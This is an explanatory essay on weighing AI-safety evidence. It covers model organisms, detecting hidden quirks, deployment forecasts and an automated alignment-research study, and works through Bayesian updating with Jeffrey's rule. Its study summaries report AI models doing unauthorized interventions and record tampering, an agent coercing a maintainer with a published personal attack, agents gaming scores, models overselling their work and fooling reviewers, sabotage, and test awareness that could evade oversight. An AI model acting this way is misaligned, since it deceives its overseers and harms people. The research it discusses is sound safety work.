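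Worst-case organisms rely on the reasoning that if a method can control the organism, it can also control the real model. Ward wrote that the hope is for the organism to be strictly harder to control than the real model. A commenter called relying on such a hope a bad security mindset. Another view in the comments was that researchers can use organisms to show that a failure mode exists, but never to prove that one doesn't. Ward replied that researchers need good reason to believe the organism is harder to control, and that he wasn't telling them merely to hope so.

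The reply is right about what the method requires, but good reasons are hard to find when nobody has seen the real case. A reader who thinks there is a 70% chance that a model organism is at least as hard to control as a real misaligned model should give a technique's success on that organism a trust weight of 70%.

For constructed organisms, Ward recommends building the same trait in several independent ways. If the resulting models behave alike, the behaviour probably comes from the trait rather than from one training method. The reasoning is the same as for testing the infusion pump in several laboratories, and it has the same weakness, because all the builders may share a mistaken idea of what the trait looks like.

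The choice of trait can reverse a result. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven methods of training a model to give similar answers when someone rewords a question or samples several responses. They applied these methods to 108 organisms, built from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 80% of runs. Two reduced emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training, in 74% and 76% of runs. For sycophancy, in which a model agreed with a user's wrong answer, every method did more harm than good, reducing it in only 12% to 42% of runs.

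The researchers hypothesise that pressure towards consistency weakens brittle behaviours and strengthens stable ones. Someone who tested the training only on reward-hacking model organisms would have concluded that it improves safety. For a naturally misaligned model, the direction of the update depends on whether its misbehaviour is brittle or stable, and we can't tell which from the experiment.

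### How much the training recipe matters

The way researchers train a trait into a model can change a study's result, even when the trait stays the same. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Model Organism Lottery* by giving small language models harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They built 61 of these models, using seven training recipes on two base models. For each quirk, they adjusted the training until nearly all the versions showed it about equally often. They then tried to discover the quirks by examining the models' internal activity.

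They also trained 96 "student" models to imitate the outputs of the organisms or of models they had prompted to show the quirk. One of their tools was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The table shows how often an investigator using the oracle identified the quirk.

| How the model acquired the quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
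| Direct training, average over recipes | 41.1% |
| Direct training, with the quirk woven into the model's original training on preferred answers | 10.8% |
| Imitating an organism trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitating an organism trained on invented documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating an organism trained on preferred and rejected answers | 5.6% |

Students of trained organisms averaged 16.3%, about 25 points below the directly trained models. The drop ranged from 5 to 55 points across six combinations of quirk and base model, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 20 points. If a similar tool identified the quirks of ordinary organisms 60% of the time, a reader could expect about 35% on students like these, with a standard deviation of 20 points in the bias. Shuffling the order of the training data barely changed the results for the one quirk tested this way, so random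 variation in training probably explains little of the spread.

That spread covers only moves between kinds of artificial model, and the move to a model that became misaligned on its own could be larger. Szablewski and colleagues used models with about a billion parameters, which they think are probably too small for more sophisticated behaviour, and altered only one stage of training. They expect quirks from earlier stages to be harder to detect.

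So far, standard organisms seem to make hidden traits look too easy to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) complicate this in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, pointing out that narrow training can damage a model, for example by making it repeat itself in ordinary conversation. They re-examined 19 of the same organisms with the *logit lens*, which translates a model's internal activity into words. It worked better on organisms that had kept more of their original abilities. Its success correlated with general knowledge (0.76) and with the quality of ordinary conversation (0.61).

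Damaged organisms may therefore make the logit lens look weaker than it is, while the standard recipes may make the activation oracle look stronger than it is. The sample of 19 is small and the correlations don't prove that the damage is the cause, but applying the same correction to both tools would be unwise.

The results also support the doubts about worst cases. Researchers had expected that mixing a quirk's training data with unrelated text would make the quirk harder to find. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle, mixing made the quirk substantially harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four, so a researcher who assumed that mixing made the test harder would have been wrong in six of the eight.

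### Testing today's models to learn about later ones

Many worries about misalignment concern models more capable than any that researchers can test now. One might expect either that more capable models follow instructions better or that they get better at working around them. Lynch and colleagues' figures for successive versions of Claude Opus don't settle it:

| Version | Unauthorized intervention in the training project | Tampered with records in a fraud scenario | Gave the wrong label |
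|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | not reported |
| Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 62.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 83.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 74.4% |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the models intervened and tampered less but mislabelled more. Part of the change is chance, and part may be because the first two scenarios were developed largely against Opus 4.5. Someone using Opus 4.6 to predict Opus 4.8 would have overestimated tampering and underestimated mislabelling. For a bigger jump in capability, a reader needs an even wider range of uncertainty, shifted in one direction only where there is a specific reason to expect a bias.

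Evaluation awareness may be such a reason. OpenAI notes that models appear to become more aware of their situation as they become more capable, and warns that future models could use that awareness to get around oversight. If so, tests of behaviour will increasingly understate the risk.

Test awareness makes improvements over time hard to interpret. Anthropic has reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in its original blackmail tests. The newer models may be less willing to blackmail, or they may be better at recognising this well-known kind of test. Either would produce the same fall in the measured rate, so researchers need new scenarios, or experiments that suppress test awareness, to distinguish the two explanations.

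### Comparing tests with deployment

Developers can check some predictions after release, as pollsters can after an election. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, simulated the release of new models in four steps:

1. They took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. They had the new model write the next reply.
3. They used another model to grade each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about using a tool.
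4. After the release, they graded real conversations with the new model in the same way and compared the rates.

They made forecasts for three GPT-5 model releases. For GPT-5.4, they finalized the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, though they had improved the method after the model's release. The other two analyses were retrospective.

The simplest question was whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 84% of the time. A traditional test, made up of prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before, covered only some of the categories, and on those it was right 54% of the time, against 92% for the simulation. Prompts chosen to provoke failure were little better than chance here at predicting which way the rates would move, though they may still be good for finding failures.

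Most forecasts of the rates were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the truth, and the average error in a comparison across three models was a factor of 1.75. If the errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that average would imply a standard deviation of the bias of roughly 0.3 in base-10 logarithms, or a factor of two. For a similar forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 conversations, the real rate would then have about a two-thirds chance of being between 5 and 20.

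A bell curve understates the chance of very large errors, as the worst error shows. In "calculator hacking", a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2. The prediction was off by a factor of 21, which is more than four times the bias spread on the log scale. A reader should add a small chance of a much larger error, as the pump engineer did for a broken alarm.

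The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Errors from the two sources sometimes cancelled, so fixing only one could make an individual forecast worse.

A harder baseline to beat was the previous model's rate, which assumes that nothing changes. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. Among the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate in 8. The old rate is therefore about as good a forecast when a new model closely resembles its predecessor, and the simulation is more useful when rates have changed.

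Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tested the simulation with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose to a factor of 2.44, and the simulation was right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would do better.

Agents are harder to simulate because they read files, run programs and depend on outside systems. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the replies of those systems. At first, a second model trying to pick out the real record mistook the simulated one for it 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original files, past replies and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the second model couldn't tell the records apart. They haven't yet compared forecasts for such agents with the outcomes, as they did for ChatGPT.

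The factor of two may not hold for rare, severe misbehaviour. The same model graded the conversations that supplied all the outcomes and scored the forecasts. If it misses a subtle kind of deception in both, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are wrong. Rare events may also be missing from the sample. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

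Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, accepts that some failures will be discovered only once people use a model. One such failure involved an autonomous agent built with OpenClaw, software that gives agents broad permissions. After a volunteer who maintains the programming library matplotlib rejected the agent's code, it published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. This happened in real use, so no test scenario provoked it, and as evidence that such agents can try to coerce people, it has none of the biases of a simulation.

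The incident is weaker evidence about frequency, because nobody knows how many similar agents were rejected and didn't attack. Suppose clean tests had persuaded a reader that such attacks happen at most once in 10 million jobs. If agents had done a million jobs by then, the chance of seeing even one attack was at most 10%. If the true rate was one in 100,000, an attack was practically certain, so the incident favours the higher rate by at least 10 to 1. But if agents had done 100 million jobs, at least one attack was practically certain at either rate, and the incident wouldn't help distinguish between them. A developer using incidents to check its tests therefore also has to count the jobs without incidents.

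## From a reassuring study to a small change in estimated misalignment risk

Most of the experiments described so far looked for misbehaviour, but in August 2026 Anthropic published one in which AI agents tried to train it away. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave the agents ten well-known alignment failures, and the agents reduced all ten. Suppose a reader thought there was a 20% chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI before she read this paper. What should her estimate be after reading it?

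### What the automated researchers did

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Four helper agents first wrote a shared survey of earlier methods. Five research agents then worked in parallel on one failure at a time, repeating this loop for up to 48 hours:

1. An agent picks a method and writes a short paper about it before it has any results.
2. A monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects any method that uses test data or imitates a stronger model.
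3. The agent trains a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate evaluator scores the trained model, and all five agents can read the result.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved. If a model answers honestly 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the training closed (70 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 50% of the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares. Closing 80% of one gap and 20% of another gives √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%. The mean is zero if any gap stays fully open, so an agent couldn't score well by improving on only one test.

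The table gives the best result for each failure, along with the extra test that Chen and colleagues kept hidden from the agents.

| Failure | Behaviour | Gap closed | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% | Text adventures that pit reward against ethics |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions planted in its data | 79% | An agent using tools |
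| Jailbreaks | Helps with disguised harmful requests | 67% | An unseen family of disguises |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% | Two-person scenes and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% | A different privacy law |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% | Unseen games from the same collection |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% | Checking summaries |
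| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's stated belief | 26% | Repeated pushback from the user |

On the hidden tests, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then picked the leading method that did best on the hidden test and tried it in conversations run by Petri, the simulated auditor from the sabotage experiment. It beat the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length. The improvement also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though the largest of these had only 14 billion parameters. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten failures together in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters.

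One trial came closer to what a developer would do. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, against 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some alignment training before the trial, and the score covers only those ten failures.

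### How strong the result is on its own terms

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures after working on them for up to eight hours. The agents searched for 6.4 hours on average, and their best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it includes some luck. If all the methods were equally good and noise moved each score by about 3 points, the best of 150 would score about 8 points above its true value, and the best of four about 3 points above. Luck of that size could explain a narrow win, but not closing 82% of a gap.

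The check for lost abilities could only reliably catch drops bigger than about 11 to 13 points, so it rules out little more than a collapse. The winning methods made the models worse at following instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

The agents also cheated occasionally. A second monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly cases where an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report was flagged. They warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

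### From measurable failures to the target claim

The study is good evidence that agents can reduce failures that researchers already know how to measure. The reader's target claim is different: say, that misaligned AI will kill at least a million people before 2050. The main differences between the study and that claim are these:

| In the study | In the target claim | How the study looks as a result |
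|---|---|---|
| Known failures with ready-made tests | Also failures that nobody has measured | Too reassuring |
| Mostly small models in short exchanges | More capable agents working for days | Too reassuring |
| No further training after the fix | Developers may keep training | Too reassuring |
| 30 minutes of training, no stronger teacher | Developers with far more time and computing power | Not reassuring enough |
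| Simulated audits | Real use, by models that may recognise a test | Unclear |

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gives a reason to put a lot of weight on the first row. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he argues that alignment would be at the easy end of the scale if developers only had to train away easily detected bad behaviour, which he expects them to manage. He worries about overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, because nobody can then check the systems' answers, and about making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well where nobody can check.

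He thinks developers have met only the easy versions of these problems. The misaligned models found so far have tended to write down their bad intentions or misbehave openly, and researchers can build scenarios that provoke this behavior. He expects later models to be better at hiding. He is most worried about training models to pursue goals in the world over long periods, such as running a business, because this rewards gathering money and influence. Developers had done little of this training when he wrote.

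If Hubinger is right, the agents would probably have succeeded whether alignment is easy or hard. Suppose the reader thinks these are equally likely and gives the agents a 95% chance of success if alignment is easy and 85% if it's hard. Their success raises her probability that it's easy from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) = 53%. This is slightly reassuring, but much less so than she might expect from the 96% in the table.

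The result also bears on Hubinger's plan, since he wants AI systems to do much of the research on the hard problems. It's encouraging that agents can do some alignment research, but they did it where they could test whether an idea worked. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt reports that when he gave Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 work that was harder to check, they often oversold their results, skipped difficult parts and stopped early. Asking another copy of the model to review the work helped, but write-ups sometimes fooled the reviewer, and runs in which the model cheated could look better while achieving less. Greenblatt points out that this is mostly his own experience with unusually demanding tasks, but it is still a reason to doubt that success on measurable failures will extend to the research Hubinger cares about most.

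Nobody has a record of past catastrophes to check the study against. But there is some evidence on a narrower question that Chen and colleagues didn't test, which is whether an improvement survives further training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained copies of a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well or badly, then gave them ordinary training in reasoning. On questions close to the documents, the copy trained on good behaviour did better, as expected. On more realistic conversations it did about as well as the copy trained on bad behaviour, and on agentic tasks the average scores of both were indistinguishable from those of a model that had seen neither set. The agents' fixes in Chen and colleagues' study came later in training and worked differently, so they may last longer, though the possibility that they won't is worth taking seriously.

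### Jeffrey's rule

The study didn't tell the reader for certain whether the fixes would work where it matters. It only shifted her opinion about that. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for this situation, in which evidence changes the probabilities of several states of the world without making any of them certain. As *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (2026) sets it out, the states must cover every possibility without overlapping, and the new probability of a claim is

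$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{claim}) = \sum_i P(\text{claim} \mid \text{state}_i) \times P_{\text{new}}(\text{state}_i)$$

The first term in each product keeps its value from before the study, because the rule assumes that the study changes how likely each state is but not the risk within each state. Philosophers call this assumption *rigidity*.

The fixes might carry over to the situations that could cause a catastrophe, they might make no difference there, or they might only hide the problem by teaching models to behave well when someone is looking. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

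| State | Risk in that state | Before the study | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes carry over | 16% | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Fixes do not carry over | 22% | 50% | 35% | 30% |
| Fixes only hide the problem | 26% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| **Total risk** | | **20.0%** | **19.6%** | **20.3%** |

The first total is 0.40 × 16 + 0.50 × 22 + 0.10 × 26 = 20. Both revisions make it more likely that the fixes carry over, yet one lowers the total and the other raises it. Moving one percentage point of probability from the second state to the first lowers the risk by 0.06 points, and moving one from the second to the third raises it by 0.04. The second revision moves 5 percentage points to the first state and 15 to the third, so it raises the risk by 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 points.

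The changes are small partly because the risks in the three states are close together. Even if the reader became certain that the fixes carry over, her estimate would fall only to 16%, because misalignment could still cause a catastrophe in ways the fixes don't address. Someone who thinks these ten failures make up most of the danger should set the three risks further apart, and would update more.

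The direction of the first revision also depends on the 26% risk in the third state, hidden misalignment. If that risk is above 34%, the same shift in probabilities raises the total. For example, a reader who puts it at 40% starts at 21.4% and ends at 21.7%.

### When the risk within each state changes too

Rigidity fails if the study also changes the risk within a state. For example, the study might also convince the reader that developers will use automated researchers to release more capable models sooner. If that adds half a percentage point to the risk in every state, the first revision gives 20.1% instead of 19.6%, so the study slightly raises the estimated risk instead of lowering it. Splitting each state into a fast-release and a slow-release version fixes this, because the study then changes only the probabilities of the states and not the risks within them.

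Philosophers have disagreed about how serious this problem is. Jonathan Weisberg argued that people who update by Jeffrey's rule can't properly revise a belief when they later learn that their reasons for it were bad. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replied that Weisberg had applied the rule to states for which rigidity clearly fails, and that with suitable states the rule does allow such revisions. So if the scoring program might be faulty, the reader should include "the scores are sound" and "the scores are faulty" in her states from the start.

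The order in which she reads studies can also matter. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) explains that a second use of Jeffrey's rule can overwrite the first. If one study leads her to give the three states probabilities of 50%, 35% and 15%, and another leads her to give them 45%, 30% and 25%, she ends at 20.3% or 19.6%, depending on which study she read last.

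She can avoid this by recording how much each study multiplies the probability of each state. The first study multiplies the probabilities by 1.25, 0.7 and 1.5, and the second by 1.125, 0.6 and 2.5. Applying both sets of multipliers, in either order, and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives 49%, 18% and 33%, and a risk of 20.4%. This assumes the studies are independent, but two studies from the same developer might not be.

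### What would separate the two revisions

The revisions differ mainly in their assumptions about how likely the fixes are to hide the problem, so the most useful evidence would show whether they hide it. Researchers could suppress a treated model's internal signs of evaluation awareness and see whether the bad behaviour returns. They could also apply the fixes to a model organism with a known hidden goal, or compare how treated models behave in tests and in real use. When training the larger models and the early Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues took a step in this direction by rejecting methods that made the models more aware of being evaluated.

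Suppose the bad behaviour returns after suppression 60% of the time if the fixes only hide it, and 10% otherwise. The table shows what each reader should then conclude.

| | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before the new test | 19.6% | 20.3% |
| Behaviour does not return | 19.0% | 19.4% |
| Behaviour returns | 22.3% | 23.5% |

Either result would move both readers' estimates in the same direction, and a return would move them by about three points, far more than the original study did. But it wouldn't show which reader had interpreted the original study correctly, because they give a return nearly the same probability (17.5% and 22.5%). Continuing to train the treated models on other tasks would help show whether the fixes carry over or fade.

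### Checking against the result that didn't happen

The reader's estimate before the study has to equal the average of the estimates she might have after it, weighted by how likely she thought each one was. Suppose she started at 20% and was 80% sure that the agents would succeed. If success lowers her estimate to 19.6%, failure would have had to raise it to 21.6%, because 0.8 × 19.6 + 0.2 × 21.6 = 20. If failure wouldn't have raised it that much, she has lowered it too much in response to the success.

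The same must hold for every state, and the first revision gets one of them wrong. It raises the probability that the fixes only hide the problem from 10% to 15%. If she gave success an 80% chance, failure would have to lower that probability to (10 − 0.8 × 15) / 0.2 = −10%, which is impossible. A result with an 80% chance can raise a 10% probability to 12.5% at most. She can reach the same 19.6% by putting 48%, 40% and 12% on the three states. Failure would then have left her with 8%, 90% and 2%, for an overall estimate of 21.6%.

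The second revision requires more surprising evidence. To raise the chance of hiding from 10% to 25%, she must have learned something she had thought at most 40% likely. A good headline result that she expected couldn't justify that change, but an unexpected detail might, such as a sign that the treated models had become better at spotting tests.

This averaging still lets the reader predict which way she'll probably update. She was 80% sure that her estimate would fall a little, but she can't expect it to fall on average. For the same reason, someone whose estimate is 20% can't think there's more than a 50% chance that it will ever reach 40%. If she thinks she'll probably say 50% after seeing next year's models, her estimate is already too low.

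This assumes that she trusts her future self. *Bayesian Epistemology*, an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the *reflection principle*, under which people should defer to what they expect to believe later. Its counterexample is someone eating spaghetti tonight who knows she'll have forgotten what she ate in a year, which gives her no reason to doubt it now. Likewise, a reader who expects to worry less next year only because she'll have got used to AI shouldn't worry less today.

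### Treating good and bad news alike

It's easy to call a simulated scenario contrived when it makes a model look dangerous and rigorous when it makes one look safe. Petri ran the conversations in both the scenario where Gemini sabotaged a training job and the audits where the agents' fixes did well. Anyone who gave the sabotage a low trust weight because a language model had invented the surroundings should also discount the audits, unless they can name a relevant difference between the two.

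Suppose two equally good studies, one alarming and one reassuring, have likelihood ratios of 2 and 1/2 at face value. A reader who starts with a 20% estimate of misalignment risk, discounts the alarming study's ratio to 1.1, and accepts the reassuring study's ratio in full ends at 12%. If she had treated the studies alike, she would still be at 20%. After every study, she can imagine the opposite result from the same design and ask whether she would have raised the same objections.

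She should also ask which studies went unpublished. Suppose an attempt to fix a failure succeeds 90% of the time if the fixes carry over and 50% of the time if they don't. If the developer announces a single attempt in advance and it succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. If the developer would instead have made three independent attempts and published any success, the chance of a publishable result is 99.9% if the fixes carry over and 87.5% if they don't, so the ratio drops to 1.14.

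Chen and colleagues report results for all ten failures, not only those with good results, but for each failure they chose the usable model with the most room to improve. OpenAI published its disappointing result about training documents, which shows that developers publish some negative findings, but a reader can't tell how many remain unpublished. Greenblatt writes that he and others found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 less aligned than Anthropic's descriptions would suggest, and he lists commercial incentives among several possible causes.

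Even a careful reader may update too much because the evidence is weak. Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler found in experiments that people infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones, and saw the same pattern in betting and financial markets. They argue that people know which way to update but not by how much, so they tend towards a medium-sized change whatever the strength of the signal. Lowering the estimated risk from 20% to 19.6% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.975. Someone who feels that a serious study deserves a noticeable response, and lowers the estimate to 15%, has treated the study as if it were about 14 independent studies of the same strength.

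### How researchers have stated their own updates

At the beginning of 2024, Hubinger listed three ways in which models might become misaligned. He gave a 5–10% chance that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, would be a catastrophic problem by itself. He gave 10–15% to later training accidentally selecting a misaligned character, and 20–25% to training on long-term goals in the world. About two years later, he lowered the first estimate to 1–5% because much larger models had still not become misaligned through prediction alone.

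That more than halves the probability of one problem, but if the three problems are independent and the other two probabilities stay at the middle of their ranges, the chance of at least one problem falls only from 37% to 34%. Hubinger similarly says he never thought most of the difficulty would be here.

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* makes a bigger revision. It lowers the estimated chance that the first AI systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold will scheme from about 25% to about 15%. Scheming here means performing well in training to protect long-term goals. Models such as DeepSeek R1 can reason at length, have a lot of knowledge about AI training and sometimes exploit flaws in how developers score them, yet their written reasoning in ordinary training shows no sign of scheming. The paper's explanation is that models still reason much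 as people do in the text they were trained on, and that the rewards in training don't push them far from it.

The post includes six predictions specific enough to test, each with a probability, and mentions evidence that points the other way. Both practices are worth copying. One weakness is that the 25% is what the writer "might have guessed" in 2022, and people often misremember how worried they used to be.

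A commenter pointed to an OpenAI model that reasoned at great length about what its graders wanted, in language that became harder to read as training went on. The post's author replied that those examples came from situations designed to tempt a model, and added that qualification to the post. The commenter also explained the absence of schemers differently, arguing that developers haven't yet trained models over long enough periods to give them hidden goals.

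Much of this disagreement is about how likely today's models would be to show signs of scheming if later systems are going to scheme. If the absence of those signs were the only evidence, a fall from 25% to 15% would need a likelihood ratio of 0.53, which corresponds to about a 47% chance that today's models would already have shown them. Someone who accepts the critic's explanation might put that chance at 10%. The ratio is then 0.9, and the 25% falls only to 23%.

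Greenblatt made forecasts instead of describing a past change. In April 2026 he gave a 70% chance that the problems he had seen would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least would no longer be among the main limits on how useful the models are. He gave a 45% chance that they would virtually disappear. But he thought it very likely that similar misbehaviour would persist on tasks that are very hard to check. If the familiar problems do disappear, readers can look up how likely he thought that was, and he can't easily cite it as a reason for optimism about the harder tasks.

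### A short form for reporting an update

The form below is filled in for the automated researchers, using the corrected split between the states. Filling one in takes a few minutes, and the first three rows should be written before reading the results.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target claim | Misaligned AI will kill at least a million people before 2050 |
| Estimate before | 20%, or odds of 1 to 4 |
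| Chance I gave this result | 80% |
| What the study found | Agents reduced ten measurable failures, mostly in small models |
| States before | Carries over 40%, does not 50%, only hides 10% |
| States after | Carries over 48%, does not 40%, only hides 12% |
| Estimate after | 19.6%, a likelihood ratio of 0.975 |
| Estimate if the agents had failed | 21.6% |
| What would reverse the direction | A risk above 46% if the fixes only hide the problem, or good evidence of hiding |
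| What I would most like to see next | Whether the failures return when researchers suppress evaluation awareness |
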